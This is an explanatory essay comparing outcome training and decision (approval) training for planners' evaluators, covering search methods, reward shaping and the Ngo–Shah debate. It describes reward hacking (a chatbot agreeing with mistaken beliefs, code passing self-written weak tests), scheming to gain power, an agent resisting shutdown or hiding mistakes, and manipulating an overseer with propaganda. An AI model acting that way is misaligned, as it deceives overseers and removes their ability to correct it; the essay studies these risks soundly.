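# Training a planner to judge long-run outcomes or immediate decisions, and what intensive search does to each

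## Planners, evaluators and the signals that train them

A planner is a system that chooses actions by generating candidates and comparing their scores. A chess program does this with moves, and a robot controller with sequences of motor commands. A language model becomes part of a planner when it drafts several solutions and another program picks one. The scores come from an evaluator, a learned function that assigns a number to a state, an action or a whole plan.

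Designers can train an evaluator in two broad ways. Outcome training fits it to what eventually happened after an action. Decision training fits it to a judgement of each action, or to an example of a good one, without using what happened later. For example, a chess evaluator could learn from the results of games in which a move was played, or from a grandmaster's ratings of individual moves. A training signal can account for the long run in one respect but not in another, so it is too coarse to describe this as a choice between judging the long run and judging the immediate decision.

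### The planner's cycle

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the cycle as decision-time planning. From the current state, the planner proposes possible courses of action, predicts where each would lead, scores the results and takes the first action of the best one. It then observes the new state and repeats the process. The predictions come from a world model, a function from a state and an action to the next state. A chess program can use the rules of the game as its world model, while a robot may need a learned simulation. Prediction is trivial in written reasoning because the next state is just the existing text with the new step added, as when a line is added to an unfinished proof. If the evaluator scores actions directly, the planner can skip prediction.

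Planners can seldom simulate all the way to the end, so they often search to a fixed depth and use an evaluator to estimate the value of everything beyond it. A search that examines every action and every possible next state takes time proportional to (number of states × number of actions) raised to the power of the depth. With three states and two actions, searching ten steps ahead already means examining about 60 million paths.

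An action's value also depends on how the planner will behave afterwards. In one of Murphy's examples, going down guarantees a reward of 20. Going up leads by chance to one of two places. In each place, one of the two next moves gives a reward of 30 and the other gives nothing, but the rewarded move differs between the places. A planner that fixes both moves in advance can expect only 15 from going up, so it goes down. It would go up if it took into account that it will see where it has landed before moving again, because it could then be sure of getting 30.

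### Three search procedures

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest search method. The planner generates n complete candidates independently, scores each one and keeps the one with the highest score. Random shooting, a similar method in robotics, tries random action sequences in the world model and picks the best. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) uses a weighted variant for mathematics problems, which adds up the scores of all samples with the same final answer and chooses the answer with the largest total.

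Beam search uses the evaluator to score partial solutions. In the procedure described in *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026), the planner holds k partial solutions, generates several next steps for each, scores the extended versions and discards all but the top k. With four partial solutions and four continuations each, it scores sixteen candidates at every step and discards twelve. It does not return to discarded candidates, so it can lose a promising start that scores badly early on. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) notes that beam search with k = 1 is greedy decoding, which takes the highest-scoring next step every time. In a variant called lookahead search, the planner extends each candidate a few steps further before scoring it.

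Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) spreads its effort unevenly, and deliberately so. It builds a tree of states in repeated passes, and *Spatial State-Action Features for General Games* (2022) divides each pass into four phases:

- Selection walks down from the current state through the part of the tree that already exists.
- Expansion adds a new state.
- Simulation estimates what that state is worth, for example by playing on from it.
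- Backpropagation carries the estimate back up the path and updates the averages along it.

During selection, a standard rule picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c · √( log N(s) / N(s,a) )

where Q(s,a) is the average result so far of taking action a in state s, N(s) counts visits to the state, N(s,a) counts how often the search has tried the action there, and c is a constant. The left-hand term favours actions that have done well and the right-hand term favours actions that the search has hardly tried. When the budget runs out, the planner takes the action with the best average at the root. AlphaZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi, adds a neural network with two outputs: probabilities over moves, which keep the tree narrow, and a value for each position, which lets the search stop before the game is over.

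Some procedures rely on the evaluator much more than others. Best-of-n with sixteen samples requires scoring sixteen finished answers. The beam search above, run for ten steps, requires about 160 scores, nearly all for partial answers. Optimisation pressure is how strongly such selection moves behaviour away from that of an unselected baseline.

### Reward, return and value

The basic quantities come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. A small example from Murphy shows all of them. A robot moves up or down, one cell at a time, in a corridor of three cells with an exit at each end. Leaving by the bottom exit gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0.

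*Reward* is the number that follows a single action, here the 1 for stepping through the bottom exit. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each situation: "always go down" is one, and "toss a coin" is another. The *return* is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a robot that walks straight down from the top cell gets its reward on the third move, so its return is 0.81.

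The *state value* V(s) is the expected return from a state under a given policy. In the middle cell, it is 0.9 for the robot that always goes down but only 0.378 for the coin-tossing robot, which wanders and sometimes leaves by the wrong exit. The *action value* Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking a particular action first and following the policy after that. For the coin-tosser in the middle cell, it is 0.603 for going down first and 0.153 for going up first. The *advantage*, Q − V, is how much better an action is than the policy's average in the same state, here +0.225 for down and −0.225 for up. Even in the same corridor, a value always depends on the policy followed afterwards, which matters a lot when values are used as training labels.

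The discount factor γ changes which actions look good. At γ = 0, under the best policy, only the last move, through the bottom exit, has a positive Q, and up and down tie at zero in the other two cells. At γ = 1, both moves from the middle cell score 1, because the robot can take a detour and still reach the exit later with no loss of reward. At γ = 0.9, going down from the middle cell scores 0.9 and going up scores about 0.73, so the robot takes the short way. The mathematics doesn't determine the right γ, and Murphy treats it as the designer's decision, like the reward.

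The *optimisation horizon* is the number of steps over which training passes later reward back to earlier actions. *TD or not TD* (2018) names two usual ways to limit it, discounting later rewards and cutting off the sum of rewards after a fixed number of steps. Discounting shrinks later rewards gradually. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its size, and one fifty steps away for about half of one per cent. With γ = 0 or a cut-off after one step, later rewards have no effect on how training reinforces an action, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call myopic optimisation in *MONA*. In the corridor, it would reinforce only the step through the exit.

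The horizon and search depth are separate settings, though they are easy to confuse. For example, a planner can search twenty moves ahead with an evaluator trained at a horizon of one, and a policy trained on the results of whole games can act without any search.

### Proxies and reward hacking

Designers rarely manage to write down exactly what they want. The *proxy* is the score that training or search optimises, and the *true objective* is what the designers wanted that score to measure. In Murphy's example, a soccer-playing agent earns extra reward for touching the ball. Touches are the proxy and winning is the true objective. The agent might learn to touch the ball and let go over and over.

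*Reward hacking* is getting a high proxy score through behaviour the designers would reject. This definition is close to the one Farquhar and colleagues use, and it depends on what designers would say if they understood the behaviour. Others have proposed more mechanical definitions. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. They prove that if every stochastic policy is allowed, this is possible only when either the proxy or the true reward is constant. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as optimising for the proxy and earning less true reward than a baseline policy, such as typical human driving. A soccer agent that wastes time on pointless touches but still wins more often than the baseline is reward hacking under the first definition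 but not under this one.

Farquhar and colleagues also classify hacks by length. A single-step hack needs one action, such as when a chatbot earns a good rating by agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. A multi-step hack needs two or more actions together, none of which is enough alone, such as when a program writes weak tests for its own code and then writes code that passes them.

### What "long-run" and "immediate" can refer to

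One difference between long-run and immediate judgment can be in what a step's label describes. If a language model solving an equation expands a bracket correctly but the expansion leads nowhere, someone labeling the step for soundness will mark it as right, while someone labeling it for future usefulness will give it a low score. The reverse can happen when a solver makes a mistake and later recovers from it. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes step verifiers, which judge whether the current step is correct, from value models, which predict whether the solution will end in a correct answer. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) similarly separates scores for a step's immediate reward from scores for its longer-term prospects, and notes that the literature often blurs the two.

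Two labels that both describe a step's future usefulness can still come from different sources. An overseer might read the step and predict how much it will help. Approval in the MONA method is a rating of this kind. The overseer may consider effects far in the future, but the rating must not depend on observing what the action led to. The label can also be calculated from the results of continuing from the step. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes the usual method, in which a model continues from the step N times, M of those runs reach the right answer, and the label is M/N. Six successes in eight runs give a label of 0.75.

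The count is an observation of how often one particular model succeeded from that point on. *SCAN* (2025) stresses that such a label estimates the completing model's chance of success and can be a poor guide to whether the step was correct. The coin-tossing robot's value in the middle cell was likewise low for reasons that had little to do with the cell.

Even with identical labels, developers must choose how far back training passes later reward. In a ten-step task where an overseer rates every step, a horizon of one means that the reinforcement of step three depends only on that step's rating. If the horizon covers the whole task, it also depends on the ratings of steps four to ten, so training reinforces step three for whatever it did to raise those ratings. Working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a later result is called the credit assignment problem. *Scalable agent alignment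 via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) observes that the form of feedback determines whether people or the learning algorithm must solve this problem. People solve it themselves when they give demonstrations or rate actions by value or advantage, but leave it to the algorithm when they only evaluate outcomes.

Five familiar training signals come out as follows.

| Signal | What the label describes | Where it comes from | How far back later reward passes |
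|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of expert moves | The move an expert made in this state | The expert's judgement | Not at all |
| Next-step reward | The immediate result of one action | Observation, right after the action | Not at all |
| Human approval | Soundness or future usefulness, depending on what the overseer rates | The overseer's judgement or prediction | Not at all at a horizon of one; further if training sums the ratings |
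| Monte Carlo value estimate | Future usefulness | Observed returns of completed runs | To every earlier step of the run, less any discount |
| Temporal-difference value estimate | Future usefulness | One observed reward plus the evaluator's own estimate for the next state | One step per update, and further over repeated updates |

Imitating an expert can teach a planner some of the expert's foresight even though each training target is a single move, because that move may be the start of a ten-move plan.

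The temporal-difference row is hard to classify because the method learns long-run values from updates that each look only one step ahead. A Monte Carlo method waits for the end of a run, then moves V(s) towards the return that followed. Temporal-difference learning updates after each step, moving V(s) towards r + γV(s′), the reward just observed plus the discounted estimate for the next state s′. Suppose the robot walks straight down the corridor, every estimate starts at zero, γ is 0.9, and each update moves the estimate all the way to its target. After one run, the Monte Carlo values from top to bottom are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, while the temporal-difference values are 0, 0 and 1. A second run raises the middle cell's temporal-difference value to 0.9, and a third raises the top cell's to 0.81, so both methods end up with the same long-run values. Temporal-difference learning would have a one-step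 horizon only if γ were 0.

The MONA method optimizes over a single step, using ratings that may concern the distant future but are not based on observed consequences. In the table, it can therefore be classed as training for the immediate decision, based on its horizon, or for the long run, based on what its ratings concern.

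## When training on outcomes and training on decisions select the same action

A score for a single action can account for everything the action will lead to. If such scores are exact, a learner with a one-step horizon picks the same actions as a learner that optimises over the whole task. Conversely, a designer can turn any set of ratings for single actions into rewards that make a full-horizon learner follow those ratings. Both results require exact signals, and learned signals are never exact.

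### Action values as rewards

Suppose a system must choose between actions A and B, with a discount factor of 0.9. A gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. B gives no reward and leads to a second state, where the system chooses between C, with a reward of 3, and D, with a reward of 1. Both C and D end the task. The table lists each action's reward, along with its Q-value and advantage under the best policy.

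| Action | Reward | Q | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (first state) | 1 | 1 | −1.7 |
| B (first state) | 0 | 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 | 0 |
| C (second state) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D (second state) | 1 | 1 | −2 |

A one-step learner trained on the next reward picks A, because 1 is more than 0, and never reaches C. If its trainer uses the numbers in the Q column as rewards instead, it picks B. A full-horizon learner trained on the original rewards also picks B.

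In every task of this kind, an optimal full-horizon learner takes the action with the highest Q in each state, while a one-step learner takes the action with the highest reward. When the reward is Q, both compare the same numbers, so they can choose differently only when actions tie. A planner with the exact Q would not need to search, because it could compare the Q-values of the available actions.

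The training signal has to match the learner's horizon. A trainer who uses Q as the reward for a full-horizon learner counts the future twice, which can badly distort what it learns. In the three-cell corridor from the previous section, the robot in the bottom cell would get a reward of 1 for leaving through the exit. It would get 0.81 for going back up and 0.9 for coming down again. If training adds up these rewards with the usual discount, moving between the two cells forever is worth about 8.5, so the robot never leaves.

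### Turning ratings into rewards

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has pointed out that the conversion also runs the other way. Let M(s,a) be any approval function, meaning any rule that gives a rating to each action in each state. Then define a reward for moving from s to s′ by action a:

R(s,a,s′) = M(s,a) − γ max M(s′,a′)

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state, and it is zero if the task has ended. A full-horizon learner trained on R will have M as its optimal Q, because the optimal Q of an action is its reward plus γ times the best Q in the next state. If we substitute M for Q, the next-state term cancels the term that R subtracts, which leaves M(s,a).

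If the ratings are the Q column of the table, the formula gives 1 for A, 2.7 − 0.9 × 3 = 0 for B, 3 for C and 1 for D, which are the original rewards. The formula also works for ratings unrelated to those rewards. Suppose an overseer dislikes B and rates A at 5, B at 4, C at 3 and D at 1. The formula then gives rewards of 5 for A and 4 − 2.7 = 1.3 for B. A full-horizon learner values B at 1.3 + 0.9 × 3 = 4 and picks A, just as a one-step learner trained directly on her ratings would.

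The reward of 1.3 is what remains after the formula removes the part that the learner will add back by itself, so it doesn't correspond to anything the overseer believes about B. To calculate it, the designer needs the best rating in the next state, which is hard to find if there are very many actions or a continuous range of them. The reward must also be able to depend on the action, because a reward based on states alone can't reproduce the overseer's preference between two actions that lead to the same state.

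The equivalence also assumes that the learner can't influence the ratings or rewards themselves. If it can, the horizon matters again, because a full-horizon learner, unlike a one-step learner, gains from steering towards a state where it can inflate its score.

### Potential-based reward shaping

Ngo's formula is closely related to reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learner. Shaping can easily change which behaviour is best. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 per move and earns 100 at a goal. If each move towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a move forward gains 2 and a move back loses 1. The rider then gains 1 from every trip forward and back, and earns the most by repeating these trips forever without reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm had this problem in 1998, when they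 rewarded a learning agent for driving towards a goal without punishing it for driving away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell found in 1999 a kind of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every move from s to s′. On the bicycle, where there is no discounting, the designer could raise the potential by 3 with each position nearer the goal. A move back then loses the 3 that the move forward gained, and a round trip costs 2, as it did before shaping.

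The proof is that adding F lowers the Q of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the order of the actions doesn't change. Klassen notes that this holds for values under any policy, which means near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal.

Setting the potential Φ(s) to V(s) under the best policy removes the need for a long horizon. In the A/B example, V(s) is 2.7 in the first state and 3 in the second, so the shaped reward is 1 − 2.7 = −1.7 for A and 0 + 0.9 × 3 − 2.7 = 0 for B. These are the advantages in the table. In any state, the best action now has an expected reward of zero and every worse action has a negative one, so learners with horizons of one step, ten steps or the whole task all pick the best action. The corridor robot would lose 0.19 by going back up and could never recover it. Advantages are therefore a safer signal than Q when it is unclear how far back training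 will pass reward. However, calculating them requires the values of the best policy, which the designer would have only after solving the task.

Shaping also explains why Ngo's formula works. His reward is the sum of two parts:

R = [M(s,a) − max M(s,·)] + [max M(s,·) − γ max M(s′,·)]

The first bracket is the action's rating minus the best rating in the same state. The second is a shaping term with potential −max M, so it doesn't change which actions are best. For the overseer who dislikes B, the first bracket is 0 for A and −1 for B. The shaping term adds 5 for A and 2.3 for B, which gives the 5 and 1.3 found above.

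The course notes *Reward Shaping* describe a partial converse by Ng, Harada and Russell, which shows that only potential-based shaping is sure to preserve the optimal policies if the designer makes no assumptions about how actions lead to states. The notes credit Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, with a similar result under weaker conditions. Other bonuses may be harmless in a particular environment, but a trainer who adds rewards for steps that look good and then trains over a long horizon has no general guarantee that the optimal behaviour is still the intended one.

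### Adding up single decisions

So far the equivalence has concerned the best policy. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved a result that covers any two policies, now usually called the performance difference lemma. In the notation used here, for a start in state s₀,

V_new(s₀) − V_old(s₀) = E[A_old(s₀,a₀) + γA_old(s₁,a₁) + γ²A_old(s₂,a₂) + …]

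where A_old is the advantage under the old policy, and the states and actions are the ones that occur when the new policy runs. In words, the total improvement is the discounted sum of the advantages of the new policy's single decisions. Long-run performance contains nothing beyond those decisions, provided that each one gets the right score.

The proof uses the same cancellation as shaping. On average, an advantage is the reward plus γV_old of the next state, minus V_old of the current state. Summing these along a run cancels the intermediate values and leaves the new policy's return minus V_old(s₀).

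In the A/B example, suppose the old policy takes A in the first state and would take D in the second. Its value is 1. If it took B and then D, it would get 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so B has an advantage of −0.1. In the second state, C has an advantage of 3 − 1 = 2. A new policy that takes B and then C improves on the old one by −0.1 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.7, which matches the difference between the new policy's value of 2.7 and the old policy's value of 1.

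The example also shows that training on such scores can favor the wrong action. B is half of the best plan, but it scores slightly below A while the old policy still chooses D. An evaluator fitted to the old policy's results would therefore recommend A. It would recommend B only after the policy had switched from D to C and someone had measured the values again. Policy iteration, a standard method in reinforcement learning, repeats these two steps and reaches the best policy if the values are exact.

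With limited data, though, the switch may never happen. The lemma sums over states that the new policy visits, but the old policy never enters the second state, so its records don't include the 2 points available there. Kakade and Langford call this a measure mismatch. They recommend starting training runs from a wide range of states, including ones the current policy would rarely reach.

### Errors in learned values

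The lemma also gives a limit on the damage from wrong scores. Take the best policy as the old one. All advantages are then zero or negative, and the loss of any other policy is the discounted sum of how far its decisions fall short. Now suppose that a learned Q is off by at most ε for every action in every state. The learner might overrate a bad action by ε and underrate the best one by ε, so the action it picks can be up to 2ε worse than the best. Adding this up over all future steps gives

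policy loss ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.9 the limit is 20ε, and at γ = 0.99 it is 200ε. In the A/B example, A and B are 1.7 apart, so errors below 0.85 can't reverse the choice, but errors of 0.9 can. For example, if the learner scores A at 1.9 and B at 1.8, it picks A and loses 1.7.

For a planner that has a learned V and can predict the next state exactly, the bound is slightly lower, 2γε / (1 − γ), because the error in the next state's value is discounted by one step. The course notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* give this version and describe it as probably loose. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, extended such a bound to Q-learning, a method that learns action values directly. They took it as partial support for using approximate values, because it shows that small errors cannot cause arbitrarily bad behaviour.

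These bounds are the same whether ε comes from noisy outcomes or from an overseer's misjudgement, and they don't settle the choice of training signal. If every reward is off by at most ε and a full-horizon learner then optimises perfectly, its loss is also at most 2ε / (1 − γ). However, rewards and Q values differ in scale. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, Q can be as large as 10, so an error of one per cent of the range is 0.01 for a reward and 0.1 for a Q. The loss is then at most 0.2 with the reward error and 2 with the Q error. An overseer who supplies Q therefore needs ten times the relative precision for the same guarantee. This comparison is for the worst case, and real errors may be much larger in some kinds of signal than in others.

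A more serious weakness is that ε is the largest error anywhere. A trained evaluator may have a small average error on familiar states and a huge one elsewhere, which makes the bound useless. More data doesn't always help. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) notes that when a function approximator such as a neural network can't represent the values exactly, policy iteration can oscillate or diverge even with unlimited data. Kakade and Langford's remedy was to change the policy gradually, by mixing in the new choices with a small probability. Their method needs a small average error over the states that the current policy visits from a given distribution of starting states, which is much easier to achieve than a small error everywhere.

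### Errors in imitation

Imitation uses no numerical values. A learner that predicted the expert's actions perfectly would match the expert's long-run results. But the learner's own actions determine which states it sees next, so even small errors can compound, as Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*.

Suppose the learner disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of the expert's states, the task lasts T steps, and the loss at each step is between 0 and 1. The learner's total loss can then exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. The learner has T chances to make a first mistake, each with probability about ε. After a mistake, it may be in a kind of state that the expert never entered and its training didn't cover, and it can keep making mistakes for up to T more steps.

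In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) collect the expert's corrections in the states the learner actually reaches. Their method, DAgger, first trains the learner on the expert's own runs. It then repeatedly lets the learner act, asks the expert what he would have done in each state the learner reached, adds these answers to the data and retrains. If the learner has an error rate of ε on its own states, its total cost over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

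For T = 50, ε = 0.01 and u = 1:

- Training on the expert's states only: T²ε = 2,500 × 0.01 = 25.
- Training on the learner's own states: uTε = 50 × 0.01 = 0.5.

The largest possible loss on the task is 50. With a one per cent error rate, the loss could reach half of that, 25, in the first case and one per cent of it, 0.5, in the second. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example in which the learner's last output becomes its next input. Their formula for it gives about 9.4 expected mistakes in 50 steps, which is below the upper limit of 25 but still almost twenty times the 0.5 that a one per cent error rate would suggest.

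The comparison somewhat favours DAgger. The learner meets a wider range of states than the expert does, so its error rate there may exceed one per cent, and the full guarantee for DAgger includes an additional constant. Someone also has to label the new states. If one mistake can ruin the whole task, u can be as large as T, and uTε is then 25 again. DAgger's advantage is greatest where an expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps, as after a slightly wide turn on an open road.

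The uTε result is another form of the performance difference lemma. The proof replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time and adds up the resulting changes in performance, so u limits how bad a single decision can be. Expert labels don't contain this information, because they mark one action as right and all others as equally wrong, even if one leads to a scratch and another to a crash. In *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2014) give the example of a learner driving near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert would steer straight, which is very easy to imitate. A learner trained only to agree with the expert might therefore learn to drive off the cliff.

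Their alternative, AggreVaTe, lets the learner act until a random moment, has it try an action, and then hands control to the expert for the rest of the run. The cost from that moment on becomes the label for the action. The learner still trains on one decision at a time, but each label now comes from what happened after the decision. This is the same as the one-step learner rewarded with Q at the start of the section, except that the values are measured rather than exact.

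The measured values reflect how well the expert would do, which can be a problem if the learner is less skilled. Ross and Bagnell imagine a short road between two cliffs and a longer, safe one. The expert drives the short road without trouble, so his costs favour it. A learner trained on those costs also takes the short road, but it can't stay on it and eventually falls. The same problem arises in the A/B example if the learner can't perform C. The second state is then worth only 1 to the learner, so B is worth 0.9 and A is the better choice, but training on the expert's Q would still teach it to pick B.

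### Who works out the consequences

Each of these methods requires someone or something to work out that B is worth 2.7. A full-horizon learner tries B, reaches C and passes the 3 back. An overseer who rates actions as they occur has to foresee the 3, and an expert has to know about it when choosing B. If the signals are exact, the learner ends up with the same ranking of A and B no matter who or what works out B's value.

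The dispute over outcome and decision training is therefore about inexact signals. An overseer rating B in advance may not know that C exists, while a learner that relies on outcomes may find a second state where the reward is 3 only because of a bug. Ngo and Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, disagree about which error would do more harm. Their disagreement depends on whether people are better at predicting an action's effects or at specifying a good result, which can't be determined from the mathematics of Q and V.

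## Why train on outcomes, and why train on judged decisions

Much of the disagreement about whether to train on outcomes or on judged decisions comes from people having different tasks in mind. In Go, people recognise a good result more easily than a good move. When a plan involves tampering with a camera, they may find the action easier to judge than the result.

### Results that are easier to check than moves

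A simple counting rule decides who has won a finished game of Go, but judging whether the 40th move was good takes a strong player, and strong players often disagree. For a game with 100 moves a side, the counting rule gives one result, while someone judging each move would have to give 200 ratings, or 200 million over a million training games. Ngo argues that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, would have taken years or decades longer to develop if people had needed to understand the advantages of each move before training it.

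In outcome training, the learner has to work out which actions led to which results. In another of Ngo's examples, an agent sends an email and its supervisor can't tell whether it was a good one. She can give a reward of zero and wait for the reply. If the reply shows that the email worked, she rewards the agent then, and training credits part of that reward to the decision to send the email. Similarly, a speech is easier to rate after hearing how the audience reacted, and a business idea is easier to rate after somebody has tried it.

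A learner trained on outcomes can also find good actions that a judge would probably have rejected. In March 2016, AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its 37th move in the second game, a stone on the fifth line from the edge, was so unusual that commentators wondered whether it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and Go players came to admire the move. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo's estimate of the chance that a human would play there was about one in ten thousand. That estimate came from a network trained to predict human moves. AlphaGo's search also used a second network, which had learned to evaluate positions from the results of games the program played against itself. This second network helped select the move despite the low estimate from the first.

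Go suits outcome training because winning is exactly what the designers wanted, however strange the moves. Most results are harder to judge. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics nobody can follow. People could approve the design and see whether it has good consequences. If they refuse whatever they don't understand, they permanently give up a large part of what the system could do.

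Some results also take too long to wait for. Ngo expects most outcome training to take place in simulation, where it is easy to play a plan through to the end, and he thinks a deployed agent could still receive rewards for what it did a week or a month earlier. For plans that take decades, he accepts that somebody has to predict the results. Long tasks also make credit assignment harder, because one reward after a thousand steps gives very little information about step twelve. Ngo says he would think better of judged decisions if long-term credit assignment proved to be a major bottleneck.

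There may also be a safety reason to avoid training on distant results. In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith argues that training systems to pursue long-term goals makes them more likely to acquire goals that extend beyond the training episode. Such goals could motivate scheming, in which a system fakes good behaviour during training to gain power. His argument also applies to short episodes if the training aims to produce long-term optimisation, so rating single actions by their distant effects may not avoid the problem.

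### Rating actions instead of futures

In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano proposes that instead of being given a goal, an agent should estimate how highly a human overseer would rate each available action if she considered it at length, and then take the action with the highest estimate. Because the agent predicts the ratings, the overseer seldom has to give them. One person can therefore oversee many agents, and an agent can predict what she would say after hours of thought with assistants and powerful computers. She can also rate very small decisions, such as which branches of the game tree a chess program should explore. Christiano thinks a system made up of billions of such decisions could be much smarter than its overseer.

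The overseer in this scheme only has to compare the actions available now, rather than evaluate the whole future. An agent that pursues good outcomes needs a standard for outcomes, and a powerful agent could affect the world for a very long time. Christiano points out in *Abstract approval-direction* that judging a future that lasts billions of years would require more knowledge and wisdom than anyone has. Whether an agent should send a particular email is a far smaller question. The overseer should still prefer the action she expects to turn out better, but she can leave a question about the distant future until a decision depends on it.

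The same essay argues that the overseer needs to know only what the agent knows. Suppose the agent must choose between two boxes, A and B, one of which contains a diamond. People could find out which one with enough investigation, but the overseer doesn't need to. She only has to judge which box is more likely to contain the diamond, given the agent's evidence and the time it has to think. If that evidence gives A a 70 per cent chance, she should rate A higher. An agent that picks A has made the right decision even if the diamond turns out to be in B.

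*Approval directed agents* gives an example of how an overseer's extra knowledge can even cause trouble. An agent must decide whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing. It believes the overseer knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. Suppose she always gives 1 to the action that is in fact best and 0 to the rest, so a crossing that ends in a fatal fall gets the same rating as a needless wait. The agent then expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for staying, so it crosses.

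Christiano suggests that the overseer should give crossing a high rating only if the agent knows that the bridge is safe. Her ratings should probably also reflect the stakes. For example, she could give 1 for crossing safely, 0.9 for waiting and −100 for a fall. Crossing then has an expected rating of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, so the agent waits. But to set these numbers, she has to estimate how bad the consequences of each action would be, which is much of the work of designing rewards.

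The person judging the agent's decisions may also find it hard to know everything the agent knows. If developers use ratings as training data, people have to work out those ratings, and *Abstract approval-direction* envisages them taking perhaps a week to do so with help from existing AI systems. Christiano leaves open whether they would then understand enough. Reading the agent's reasoning could help, but *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, September 2026) describes keeping automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning during training, which limits their ability to judge its steps.

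The last part of Christiano's case is that people can correct errors as they occur. If an apathetic overseer rates actions superficially, an agent that follows her ratings will do careless work, and somebody will soon notice. An agent with a slightly wrong goal is more dangerous, because it has a reason to hide the mistake from anyone who might correct it. Approval also makes an agent easy to stop. If the overseer gives shutting down the highest rating, the agent shuts down, even if it calculates that continuing to run would be better for its users.

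This protection fails if the overseer approves of actions that conceal the mistake. It also fails if reading a proposal can distort her judgement, a concern that *Abstract approval-direction* lists, because the proposal then does harm before anyone carries it out. An agent that compares a few ordinary proposals is unlikely to come across one like this, but an agent that searches billions for the highest rating might well. The claim that approval fails gracefully is therefore most convincing for agents that choose among actions similar to those the overseer already knows how to judge.

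Training on judged decisions limits performance. Christiano accepts that an approval-directed agent can choose no better than the weaker of agent and overseer. In chess, it plays moves that the overseer thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. In Go, it would have played AlphaGo's move 37 only if the overseer could have seen the point of it, perhaps after long analysis. Christiano proposes improving the overseer along with the agent, for example by having earlier agents advise her.

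### Whether approval removes the bad incentives

In 2020, Ngo argued against training agents on approval, and Shah defended it. They agreed that exact approval and exact reward are formally equivalent. Shah also granted that if people could specify rewards correctly, making them rate actions instead would be a significant handicap. They disagreed about what happens when people make mistakes.

Ngo requires the agent to be competitive, meaning about as capable as one trained on outcomes. To train such an agent through approval, the overseer has to predict what actions lead to so that she can tell which ones work. If a designer rewards an agent for collecting berries, a capable agent may gain from acquiring land or preventing its own shutdown, since both would help it collect more. Suppose an overseer instead approves of whatever she expects to produce more berries. If she predicts correctly,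 she will approve of the same actions, so the agent still has an incentive to take them even though the overseer now predicts their results.

Shah replies that an overseer who sees an agent trying to take over the world to get berries will disapprove. Ngo answers that a designer could equally write a reward that penalises unauthorised power, as long as people are equally good at noticing it in both cases. Alex Turner, another AI researcher in the discussion, thinks this is probably the crux.

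Shah believes people are better at judging actions than at assigning rewards, because they find it natural to say whether an action was a good idea and unnatural to think in terms of rewards. He cites a boat-racing game in which an agent collected points by going round in circles instead of finishing the race. A person rating its actions would not have approved of the circling. But he concedes that a person handing out rewards would probably have prevented it too, so the example mainly shows the advantage of a human judge over an automatic score.

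Ngo accepts this for tasks where people already know what the agent should do. But when an agent invents a new strategy, people don't know how valuable its actions are. He expects them to rate an action by predicting its outcome and judging how good that would be, in which case they might as well wait and look at the outcome. Shah doubts that people usually decide this way. He thinks they mostly follow habits and rules of thumb. His example is that most people don't compare outcomes before they reject killing one person to save five with his organs. He also assumes that the overseer is more capable than the agent, for instance a person assisted by several AI systems. He agrees that if the agent were more capable, the overseer would probably have to judge by consequences. By the end, both thought they mainly disagreed about whether overseers can give useful approval without judging by consequences.

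They also disagreed about manipulation. Ngo imagines an agent that writes novels one paragraph at a time and plans to fill a book with propaganda in favour of AI. To rate the opening paragraph, the overseer tries to predict the rest of the book. If her prediction is detailed enough to include the propaganda, it may influence her as the finished book would, leading her to rate the opening more highly. If her prediction is too rough to include the propaganda, she may also miss what would make the book a bestseller.

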